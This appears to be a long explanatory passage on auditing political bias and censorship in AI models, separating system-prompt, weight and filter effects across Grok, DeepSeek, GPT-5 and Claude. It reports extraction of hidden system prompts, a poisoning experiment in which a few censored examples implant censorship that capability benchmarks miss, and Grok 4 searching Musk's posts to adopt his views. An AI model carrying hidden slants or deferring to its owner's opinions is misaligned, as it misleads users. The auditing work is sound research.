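Anthropic had recently updated the Claude app's prompt to ask for behaviour this test rewards. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably influence even-handedness and that differences in configuration might affect the results. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could therefore come from the models, from Claude having a system prompt when GPT-5 did not, or from both. A missing prompt was not always a handicap, since Gemini came first without one, while Llama came last by a wide margin despite having one. But the table doesn't include scores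 for any of the six models with its prompt added or removed.

The reasoning settings also differed, with thinking on for Grok 4, off for Claude, and set low for GPT-5 and Gemini. The result for Grok depends on xAI's repository, which was incomplete at least once in 2025.

Grok is the clearest example of the danger of comparing scores across studies. Grok 4 scored 96 percent in Anthropic's own test, but Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public question set on it, apparently without xAI's prompt. Retraining may have caused the drop, but the prompt and the judge changed as well as the model. The judge is probably not the main cause. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of responses that Claude failed, for example when one response was pleasant but vague. If GPT-5.5, which judged the later test, is similarly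 lenient, the change of judge should have raised Grok's score. That leaves the prompt and the weights, and the two published scores are not enough to separate their effects.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded in ways that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored the responses from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent.

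OpenAI does not say whether the models had ChatGPT's system prompt when they answered, so the improvement could come from new weights, a new prompt or both. The test also excluded web search. Separately, OpenAI applied the same scoring to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which came from the full product, and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of responses showed any sign of political bias. But most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so the low figure partly reflects what they ask, and comparing it with the scores on the 500 questions would not reveal the effect of the prompt.

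### What the provider adds to a bare call

Comparing a product's answers with those from a call made without a system prompt is useful only if the model receives no other instructions in that call. Callers can be sure they sent none, but the provider may add some.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 a hidden system prompt that was present even in API calls. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, August 2025) describes asking the model for the current date through the API with no system prompt. GPT-5 gave the right date, which it could not have learned in training. Willison then added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the right date in French, so the hidden text had stayed in place alongside his.

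The rest of the hidden text is less certain, because it comes from people who persuaded the model to print it. The version Willison reproduces describes GPT-5 as an assistant "accessed via an API" and sets a level for the length of its answers. *TO OPENAI* (2025), a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes the same opening sentences and an instruction to avoid heavy formatting. The match makes it unlikely that the model invented the text, unless one source copied the other. A post in another thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, quotes a different set of defaults, with instructions to be concise and to engage warmly. If both sets of instructions are accurate, OpenAI has used at least two versions.

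None of these lines mentions politics, but they could still affect political answers. A model told to be concise may drop the counterargument from an answer about rent control, and one told to be warm may be more inclined to agree with the user. Nobody has measured either effect. The larger problem is that OpenAI can edit this text at any time. If it did so between two bare calls, the answers might shift, and an auditor who believed the prompt was empty would attribute the shift to retraining. The date also changes daily, so an auditor cannot send GPT-5 exactly the same input in March and in July.

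A model can also change while its name stays the same. xAI lets developers use an alias, a general name that points to the current version. According to xAI's *Release Notes*, when the company released version 3.0 of its voice model, sessions that used the alias grok-voice-latest moved to it automatically. Text models appear to work the same way. A copy of xAI's migration guide hosted by Glama, a third-party site, explains that "grok-4" means the latest stable version, whereas "grok-4-0709" is one particular release. An auditor who sends the same request to "grok-4" twice, some months apart, could be questioning two sets of weights.

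Settings the caller leaves blank also get default values. xAI's *Inference API* lists a model whose reasoning effort can be low, medium, high or extra high, and defaults to high. The app may use a different level.

By contrast, Grok can search the web and X through the API only when the developer includes those tools in the request, according to Real Python, a site for programmers. In 2025, Grok 4 sometimes read Musk's posts before it gave an opinion, and a bare call removes that influence together with the system prompt. If an auditor asked the public Grok and the bare model about Israel and got different answers, the cause might be xAI's instructions or what Grok had found on X.

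An auditor can deal with most of these problems by using a dated model name, setting the search and reasoning options explicitly, and running every condition on the same day. Instructions that the provider adds are harder to deal with because the caller cannot remove them. Asking the model for the date is an easy way to test for an added instruction that states it, but an instruction that leaves no obvious trace would go unnoticed.

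### Is a model without a prompt neutral?

A model's answers without its system prompt still reflect the company's choices, so it is a mistake to treat them as the model's real opinions, which the prompt then distorts. The Decoder's reading of the Times test comes close to this mistake, with Unprompted Grok as the undistorted version.

Anthropic uses the system prompt to discourage Claude from volunteering political opinions, and since early 2024 it has also trained Claude on written character traits that serve the same purpose. One trait is to try to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Calling the model without its system prompt removes the prompt's instructions but keeps the effects of the training. If xAI had trained Grok on the lines about biased media instead of putting them in a prompt, Unprompted Grok would have had the same slant, and the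 comparison would have shown no difference.

Few people use a model without a system prompt, since apps have prompts and businesses that build on the API usually write their own. Companies also use prompts to fill gaps in a model's training, as Anthropic did when it told Claude Opus 4.6 who was president, so a strange answer from a model without a prompt may reflect old training data rather than a political leaning.

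A question asked without a system prompt still gives the model context. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a questionnaire by itself signals who is asking. The wording of the question is also context. In the test by Phan and colleagues, Claude's scores changed enormously when only the wording did, and it is hard to say which scores would represent the real Claude.

These are good reasons not to call the bare model neutral, but a reference point does not have to be neutral to be useful. Zero degrees Celsius is an arbitrary place to start counting, and a thermometer still shows correctly how much warmer it has become since morning. The same holds for an edit to a system prompt. On fixed weights W, with S₀ as the old prompt and S₁ as the new one:

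Y(W, S₁) − Y(W, S₀) = [Y(W, S₁) − Y(W, ∅)] − [Y(W, S₀) − Y(W, ∅)]

The bare model's score appears twice on the right side of the equation and cancels. Suppose answers average 5 with the old prompt, 3.5 with the new one and 6 with no prompt. The old prompt then moves answers 1 point to the right of the bare model and the new one moves them 2.5 points, so the edit accounts for the 1.5-point difference. If the bare model had scored 7 because of some hidden default that the prompts override, those effects would be 2 and 3.5 points, but the edit would still account for 1.5.

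The objection therefore weakens some claims much more than others. The claim that xAI's edit of 11 July moved Grok to the right on economic questions does not depend on the bare model. The claim that Grok is conservative because of its prompt does, because it needs a baseline, and a different baseline would give a different answer. For claims about retraining, bare calls to the old and new weights show how retraining changed the model's behavior without a prompt. Users see the new weights combined with a prompt, and the effect there may be larger or smaller.

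An auditor who wants to attribute a political shift to a product's system prompt can compare that prompt with an empty one, a single line such as "You are a helpful assistant", and a neutral prompt written for a business. If Grok's answers are more conservative under xAI's instructions than under any of these three baselines, the choice of baseline matters little. If this holds only against the empty prompt, the difference may have more to do with how the model behaves without instructions than with what xAI told it.

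## Comparing an assistant with an open copy of its weights

Even with a bare API call, the provider can add hidden text to the request or replace the weights behind a model's name. Running the model on a computer the auditor controls removes both risks. Some companies release a model's weights for anyone to download, use and modify. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on Chinese open models, explains that people can then run the model outside the developer's app and API. If the downloaded weights are the same ones a deployed assistant runs on, they are an open-weight twin of that assistant.

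Comparing an assistant with an open copy of its weights gives outsiders more control than any other method. The auditor knows which weights produced each answer, can read every word that goes into the model, and can measure Y(W, S) for any system prompt or for none. The developer cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded, so a sceptic can rerun the test on the same weights years later. A local copy also lacks the assistant's filters and search tool, so if the app keeps refusing a question that the copy reliably answers, the refusals come from something around the model.

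A wrong setting or a missing line in the system prompt can still change the open copy's answers. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by running the published weights on cloud computers. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI used the settings and system prompt that DeepSeek recommends, then reproduced the company's own score on a set of difficult science questions to rule out errors. The evaluation did not cover politics, but an auditor could run the same check before asking political questions.

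### Twins and siblings

Many open models are related to an assistant but don't share its weights. Google's Gemma models, for example, draw on the research behind Gemini. Timoneda's audit of six companies' systems used Gemma to represent Google, and Gemma declined to take a side on abortion whatever the user's politics. This is good evidence about Gemma, but the Gemini app uses a different model. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, is likewise no substitute for the GPT-5 models in ChatGPT.

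A copy can also stop matching the original after someone downloads it. Hosting companies often quantize weights, storing each number less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This slightly changes the probability of each next word. Other companies train the weights further. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, retrained DeepSeek's R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. R1-1776's answers about Taiwan therefore reflect both companies' training.

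The version has to match too. If a company updates the model in its app in May, the weights it published in January match the January assistant and are related to, but not the same as, those of the current one.

### What DeepSeek's app removes

DeepSeek is the best case for this method because it published the weights of R1 and also ran the model in a popular app. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) asked the app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The app began to display information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and wrote: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It did the same when asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

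The deletion points to a filter, since the model had already produced the text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor the user's request and the model's reply, and can interrupt or overwrite an answer. The company has a legal reason to run them, since China's censorship standards for LLM services are strict and legally mandated, according to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*.

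Finding less censorship in local versions of DeepSeek R1 does not show that the filter did all the censoring, because the local version may be a different model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the release, states that censorship appears to be absent when the model runs locally. Fortune found censorship far less consistent in the smaller "distillations" of R1 that people could run themselves. But a distillation is a small model trained on the output of a large one, not a copy of the large model's weights. The full R1 is much too large for a laptop. DeepSeek built it from an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters and would fill about 671 gigabytes even at one byte each.

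### What remains in DeepSeek's weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed that the full R1 model censors answers even without the app. They gathered questions on sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. To exclude ordinary safety refusals, they dropped questions that any of three other models flagged as unsafe or harmful. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

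The safety check matters because Chinese topics and dangerous requests often overlap. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 questions about the Chinese Communist Party that had looked suitable. In January 2025 the security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek and concluded that the company was "beholden to CCP policy", according to The Washington Times (2025). The matching number suggests that Promptfoo used the same set, in which case many of the refusals it counted may have had little to do with China.

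R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on censored questions it left the reasoning blank. In 97.3 percent of these cases it then gave a stock answer favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times, and in the remaining 2.7 percent it refused outright. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship in the weights. The app's filter can be told apart from this censorship because it replaces text the user has already seen.

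Naseh and colleagues chose the 10,030 questions because R1 censored them, so that set cannot show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored every answer on 66 of the topics and more than 90 percent of the answers on 86. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward. When they translated the original questions, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi, so the results of an audit in one language can be badly wrong for another.

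They then put the same 10,030 English questions to R1's relatives:

| Model | Relation to R1 | Share of answers censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | The earlier model from which DeepSeek built R1 | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models | Small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output | 0.15–0.30% |
| R1-1776 | R1 after Perplexity's further training | 0% |

Anyone who judged R1 by a distilled model would have concluded that its weights contained almost no censorship. The early reports probably contain this mistake.

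The figure for V3 is more useful for tracing a shift, because V3 and R1 came from the same company about a month apart. The table exaggerates the gap, since its questions are ones that R1 is known to censor. But China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) also found a gap, with V3 giving complete answers to 52 percent of the group's sensitive questions in Chinese and R1 to 30 percent. It found even more stock answers in R1-0528, a May 2025 update that tended to evade the question in language resembling official statements. The training that turned V3 into R1, and R1 into R1-0528, is the most likely cause of these changes. Anyone can check this by running the published weights of each version side by side.

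Changing a model's answers in this way takes very little training. Naseh and colleagues added a few questions about Taiwan, with R1's censored answers, to 1,000 examples meant to teach a small model to reason. After training with ten added questions, the model censored its answers to 82 percent of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 percent. The censorship also spread to Chinese topics that the added questions did not mention. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, and some improved, so an ordinary capability benchmark would not have revealed the censorship.

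### The US government's test

In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. Ticong infers that the censorship is in the model, and the inference is sound because CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's API.

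The local setup can apply only to the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI must have reached those two through a company's servers, with any text the company adds there. The US government also had a stake in the result, and the Commerce Secretary presented the findings in the announcement as proof that "American AI dominates". This matters less because the DeepSeek weights are open, so a critic can download the same models and ask them other questions.

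CAISI's percentages are much smaller than those of Naseh and colleagues because CAISI measures the average share of Party talking points that a model goes along with when it answers. A flat refusal repeats no talking points and would presumably score zero, but Naseh and colleagues would count it as censored. Scores also depend on the questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a later test with an expanded question set, in which R1-0528 scored about 26 percent in Chinese. CAISI warns against comparing these scores directly with the earlier ones.

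### The API and the hidden overlap

It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek's own API filters the model's answers. CAISI avoided that API, and Naseh and colleagues reached V3 through Microsoft's Azure service. An auditor could send the same questions to DeepSeek's API and to a local copy of the same version, with identical settings. If both returned blank reasoning and the same stock paragraph, the weights would be enough to explain the answer. If only the API cut off a reply halfway, the cause would be a filter on DeepSeek's servers, which would affect businesses that build on the API as well as users of the app.

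Subtracting the local copy's refusal rate from the app's gives only the minimum share of answers that the filter could block. If the app fails to answer 90 of 100 questions and the local copy fails to answer 60, the app's other layers must be responsible for at least 30 failures. But the filter might also block the other 60 if the weights began to answer them, so by itself it could stop anywhere from 30 to 90 answers. DeepSeek could therefore retrain its model to discuss Tiananmen freely, and people using the app might not notice.

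### Llama 4, where the prompt is public too

The same comparison can separate the effect of a prompt from that of the weights if the company publishes both, as Meta has for Llama 4. Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's even-handedness test while running with Meta's prompt. Repeating the test on the same weights without the prompt would show how much of the low score the prompt causes, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Its result would apply to the prompt Meta recommends to developers, which may differ from the one in Meta's own assistant.

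### Checking that an API serves the published weights

Few researchers own enough hardware to run the largest open models, so many rent access from a hosting company that claims to run the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check such claims. The auditor sends the same prompts to the company's API and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects several answers from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

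The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. The version that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment. The auditor then computes a distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = (average similarity within the local answers) + (average similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

Suppose the answers are single letters, and the local copy answers A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, while the API answers A 40 percent and B 60 percent. Two local answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two API answers with probability 0.52, and one answer from each with probability 0.46. D is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If the API served the same weights in the same way, D would be zero apart from chance. To estimate how large D gets by chance, the auditor can draw many more answers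 from the local copy or use the permutation test described earlier.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets, ten times each. With these 250 answers per model, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked version. (A watermarked model favours certain words so that someone can later recognise its text.) The test was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization.

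The result for further training matters more for political audits. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code. After the model had seen each example once, the test had a better than even chance of detecting the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Retraining seems to affect a model's text even on unrelated subjects. An auditor may therefore be able to detect new weights without asking about politics, but training that had no political effect could also trigger the test.

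They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model offered by one company) in summer 2024. All were advertised as one of four Llama models, but 11, including every Perplexity endpoint, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider heard about the research before publication.

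These results are a reason to be cautious about political studies that query a model through a hosting company. Naseh and colleagues questioned V3 through Azure and R1-1776 through Perplexity's API, so their figures are reliable only if both companies served the models faithfully. Azure's Llama endpoints passed in 2024, but that is weak evidence of how it served a DeepSeek model a year later.

As with Prompt Detective, a failed test does not show what caused the difference, and a pass does not rule out a small one. An auditor interested in politics should therefore include the political questions themselves among the prompts.

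Later methods need fewer answers from the API. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy. The auditor ranks the API's answer among the local ones by its probability under the local model. If the weights are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster at one end over many prompts suggest a different model. The test requires the local model's probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute. Like Model Equality Testing, it compares distributions of answers, so neither method can verify a single reply.

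### Grok's missing twin

xAI has published weights for two generations of Grok. It released Grok-1 in 2024 and the next generation in August 2025. Musk called the second release Grok 2.5, xAI's top model of 2024, while the files carry the name Grok 2, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The licence allows free use for research but forbids using the model to train other large AI models. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* puts the download at about 500 gigabytes and reports that running it takes eight graphics processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. A university could manage that, but most journalists could not.

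Neither release is the model behind the Grok assistant that caused controversy in 2025, which ran on Grok 3 and then on Grok 4. When xAI released the older weights in August, Musk promised to release Grok 3 in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he answered "Yes" in February 2026 when asked whether Grok 3 would be made openly available, but there is no sign that xAI had published the weights by late 2026.

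Grok 3 is also gone from xAI's API, so outsiders cannot run the most useful repetitions of the 2025 tests. If The New York Times ran its dated prompts on Grok 3, outsiders cannot ask its 41 questions again, add repeats to see which shifts exceed chance, or remove the lines of the 6 July edit one at a time. Researchers still have the system prompts and can re-score saved answers, but they cannot collect new answers from the old weights.

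The weights that xAI did publish can help test its claim that the language model was not to blame for the antisemitic posts of July 2025. An auditor could run Grok 2.5, Llama 4 and other open models many times on the instructions that xAI blamed and some of the public threads. If several unrelated models echoed the hatred in the threads, that would support xAI's claim. If only Grok 2.5 did, something in xAI's training would look like a more likely cause. The test would not settle how Grok 3 itself behaved, but other researchers could repeat it on exactly the same weights.

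If xAI does release Grok 3, auditors should check which version it is, because the model was in use for months and The Decoder suspected further training as early as April 2025. Researchers could use Model Equality Testing to compare the downloaded weights with answers they saved from the API in 2025, provided they had recorded the exact prompts and settings and asked each question about ten times.

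## Dividing one shift between prompt and weights

xAI edited Grok's instructions and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in the same week of July 2025, so either change, or both, may have moved the political answers that users saw. To divide a shift like that, an auditor needs four measurements: the old weights and the new weights, each under the old prompt and the new one.

### Four scores from one list of questions

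In an invented example, a company releases new weights and edits the system prompt in the same week. An auditor who has the old and new versions of both asks all four combinations the same yes-or-no political questions and records the percentage of answers that take the conservative side. A higher score means further to the right, unlike on the 0-to-10 scale used earlier.

| | Old prompt (S₀) | New prompt (S₁) |
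|---|---|---|
| Old weights (W₀) | 40 | 52 |
| New weights (W₁) | 46 | 70 |

Users saw the score go from 40 to 70, a total shift of 30 points. With Y(W, S) as the average score for weights W under prompt S, each change on its own had this effect:

Prompt effect = Y(W₀, S₁) − Y(W₀, S₀) = 52 − 40 = 12

Weight effect = Y(W₁, S₀) − Y(W₀, S₀) = 46 − 40 = 6

These add up to only 18. The other 12 points appear only when the new prompt meets the new weights, and they are the interaction:

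Interaction = Y(W₁, S₁) − Y(W₁, S₀) − Y(W₀, S₁) + Y(W₀, S₀) = 70 − 46 − 52 + 40 = 12

The new prompt shifted the assistant's answers by 12 points with the old weights and by 24 points with the new weights. The interaction is the difference between these shifts, 12 points.

The prompt's share of the 30-point shift depends on which change we apply first. If we change the prompt and then the weights, the score goes from 40 to 52 to 70, so the prompt gets 12 points and the weights 18. If we change the weights first, the score goes from 40 to 46 to 70, so the prompt gets 24 points and the weights 6. When the two changes reach users on different days, we can follow the release order, but 12 of the points in the second step still depend on the first change staying in place. When they arrive together, there is no natural order to follow.

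One option is to average the two orders, which gives the prompt (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 points and the weights (18 + 6) / 2 = 12. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, splits the interaction equally. An equal split favours neither side, but the data don't require it, so attributing 60 percent of the shift to the prompt would depend on a convention. Publishing all four scores is better because it lets readers see how much the result depends on the order.

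Epidemiologists face the same problem when two causes contribute to one disease. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, gives the example of oral contraceptives and a mutation called factor V Leiden. Each raises a woman's risk of a blood clot in a vein, and the two together raise it by much more than the sum of the separate increases. If a woman with both develops a clot, it therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of it came from the pill.

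The guide also points out that an interaction depends on whether we add or multiply effects. In the invented example, the new prompt multiplies the old weights' score by 1.3, and the new weights multiply the starting score by 1.15. Multiplying these effects predicts a score of 40 × 1.3 × 1.15, or about 60, for the new prompt and new weights together. If that fourth score had been 60 instead of 70, there would have been a small interaction when adding (60 − 46 − 52 + 40 = 2) and practically none when multiplying. The example's score of 70 is above what either method predicts. An auditor who finds only a small interaction should check whether it appears under both methods before drawing conclusions from it.

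Interactions also take more answers to measure, because the calculation uses four noisy averages instead of two. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the 12-point prompt effect on the old weights, at the usual 5 percent threshold, the auditor needs about 270 answers for each combination. Detecting the 12-point interaction takes about 520 for each.

Auditors often cannot fill in all four cells. Suppose one auditor can test only the new weights, and another has only saved answers from the old weights under both prompts. The first measures a prompt effect of 24 points and concludes that the prompt explains 80 percent of the shift. The second measures 12 points and concludes that it explains 40 percent. Both worked carefully, but neither could have detected the interaction. For Grok in July 2025, outsiders can no longer measure the old row because xAI has withdrawn Grok 3. If the Times ran all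 its dated prompts on one model, it measured only one row of the table.

### "It was only the prompt"

xAI said that the cause of the posts of 8 July 2025 was independent of Grok's language model. Claims of this kind rest on two premises: the answers moved when the text moved, and the weights were the same before and after. If both are true, and search, filters and the rest of the product also stayed put, then the change in the answers came from the text.

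A prompt replay guarantees the second premise, but outsiders studying a live assistant have to assume it. That assumption is plausible for the "white genocide" replies of May 2025, which started and stopped within a day, but much less plausible for the whole of July, when xAI released Grok 4.

The main objection is that, even if both premises are true, a prompt can only draw out what training has already put into the model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, made a version of this argument in the NPR story carried by Michigan Public. He was not surprised by Grok's toxic replies, because developers first train language models on unfiltered text from the internet, and he thought the new instructions had encouraged the bot to reproduce some of it.

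The software developer Ian Bicking went further in a comment that Willison reproduces in *14 posts tagged “grok”*. He called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, because a small edit could not push other models into racism and Nazism. Willison, who had blamed the prompt himself, called the point astute and added that if an edit could unlock such behaviour, xAI must be much less careful about model safety than its competitors.

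The claim about what changed still holds. With the weights held fixed, the whole shift comes from the edit, whether it is 12 points or 24. But the objection shows that the size of the shift depends on the weights, so the model is part of the explanation even when it has not changed. If a landlord stores petrol in the basement and a tenant drops a cigarette there, the cigarette explains why the house burned down when it did, but the landlord is still partly responsible.

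Bicking's statement about other models is a separate empirical claim, and nobody seems to have tested it by giving the 8 July instructions to Grok's competitors. However, there is plenty of evidence that the same political instruction shifts some models' opinions a lot and others' hardly at all.

### How far the same words move different models

*Political Plasticity* measures how far a model's answers follow the political cues it receives. It expands 20 questions that J. C. Lester published in 1996 into 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. It tests eight small models run locally, the largest with eight billion parameters, and several larger ones through APIs. It pushes each model to the left, then to the right, and compares the number of yes answers.

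| How the researchers pushed the model | Result |
|---|---|
| A short system prompt assigning a "left" or "right" role | Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano moved clearly on both sets of questions; most others, including GPT-4.1, barely moved |
| A system prompt listing left or right positions on nine topics | Much the same |
| Four example questions with slanted answers in the user's message | Large shifts, mostly on economic questions |
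| Between one and nine such examples | The more examples, the larger the shift |
| The same examples, with test questions reworded so that "yes" was the conservative answer | Most models moved further, but in the wrong direction; the Gemma and GPT-5 models behaved as before |

The last result casts doubt on many of the shifts in the rows above it. The researchers suspect that models had seen similar questionnaires in training and recognised the format. The examples may also have made some models say yes more often regardless of the question, which would look like a political shift unless the questions were also reversed. In a final experiment, they mixed questions of both kinds, gave nine examples and repeated the test in six languages. The GPT-5 models shifted in all six. Llama 3.3 70B, which is far larger than the models run locally, hardly shifted in English.

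Counting answers also overstates the movement. A model whose chance of saying yes rises from 49 to 51 percent has changed its most likely answer, but a user would notice almost nothing. When the researchers averaged the probabilities instead, the system prompts had a much weaker effect, even on the three models that had moved most.

The contrast between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini is the most useful part for anyone tracing a shift, because both models come from OpenAI. Suppose a business wrote a conservative system prompt for GPT-4.1, saw little effect, and left it in place. After a switch to GPT-5 mini, the product's answers could move right. In the two-by-two table, this is a weight effect because only the weights changed.

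Bare API calls could easily miss it, so the auditor has to send the product's own prompt to both versions.

Other studies also find that models respond differently to the same prompt. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all the models tested moved as intended when given a "right-authoritarian" label. A "left-libertarian" label moved Llama 3.1 8B and every model with 70 billion or more parameters to the left, but it moved three smaller models to the right. Of these, Qwen2.5 7B moved right on economic questions about twice as strongly, relative to the spread of its answers, under the left-libertarian label as under the right-authoritarian one. An auditor who knew only the wording of the left-libertarian prompt would have predicted the wrong direction for these three models.

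A model's starting position does not reveal how far a system prompt will move it. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested models with system prompts in favour of individual rights or of government authority. Gemma 3 27B started with the second-lowest support for restricting rights but moved the most, and Claude Sonnet 4 moved the least.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that larger versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 follow political personas more closely than smaller ones, and that detailed persona descriptions help only models with at least eight billion parameters. A company that moves to a larger model to get better answers may therefore also strengthen the political effect of its existing prompt.

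Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, measured an interaction of this kind directly, though between competing models and not between two versions of the same one. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered 70 questions under 12 ideological system prompts and a neutral baseline, ten times each, for 63,700 responses in all. They then worked out how much of the variation in scores came from each source:

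| Source of variation | Economic questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Which model answered | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Interaction of the two | 8.4% | 5.1% |

The interaction is three to seven times as large as the effect of the model alone. On these figures, models differ mainly in how they respond to instructions, and less in the positions they take without them.

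Bućan and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of the variation in their test to prompts, but they say this share is high partly by construction, because they wrote their 12 prompts to cover the whole political range. The prompts ran from 70 to 250 words, and the most extreme authoritarian one presented order as sacred and control as salvation, whereas xAI's July edits were a few lines about media bias and political correctness. Bućan's paper also cites an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues, who kept the persona the same, varied only the wording of the questionnaire, and found that the model accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. A factor that a test varies widely will account for much of the variation, so neither percentage can be applied to a particular prompt edit and a particular round of training in a deployed assistant.

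These results seem to conflict with *Political Plasticity*, in which system prompts had little effect. Bućan and colleagues used longer personas and newer, larger models, which probably explains most of the difference. If so, the effect of a prompt again depends on the model.

Prompts can also shift a model only so far. For five of the seven models, the most radical left-wing prompt produced economic answers that were less left-wing than those from a milder version. Bućan and colleagues argue that a company can shift a model's default position with instructions, but needs retraining or a similar intervention to change the range of positions that instructions can produce. They did not alter any weights, so they leave to future work whether training causes these limits. If they are right, that would fit Musk's complaint about Grok's system prompt.

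The prompt may be the only thing that changed on a given day, but that is a poor defence of the model, because another model might have barely responded to the same edit.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 is a harder case to divide between prompt and weights. It sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before giving an opinion, without any published instruction to do so, and xAI reduced the behaviour by adding an instruction.

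The fullest outside account is *Grok* (Willison, 2025), a post published two days after the launch. Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok's displayed reasoning began with statements that it had no personal opinions and that the question was controversial. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions* reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard had got the same answer after Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages.

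Willison looked for an instruction that would explain this. Grok readily printed its system prompt, which told it to search for sources representing all parties. He also got it to print the instructions for its search tool. Neither text mentioned Musk. The prompt allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to any user who asked, which suggested to Willison that xAI was not trying to hide them.

His best guess was that Grok looks for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because the prompt identifies it as "Grok 4 built by xAI" and the model has learned that Musk owns xAI. If he is right, a line in the prompt that has nothing to do with politics is part of the explanation.

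The effect of the question's wording supports this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ignored the demand for a single word and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. When another user asked for Grok's own view, it searched for its earlier statements and answered "Palestine". In both runs that asked for Grok's opinion, it searched for an existing opinion to adopt. The Decoder notes that a question about the best type of mango did not prompt a search for Musk. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of Grok's reasoning that states the connection: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

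A model's displayed reasoning does not reliably explain why it produced an answer. The searches are better evidence because Grok actually ran them and users could see the results. However, few runs are documented, and their outcomes differed.

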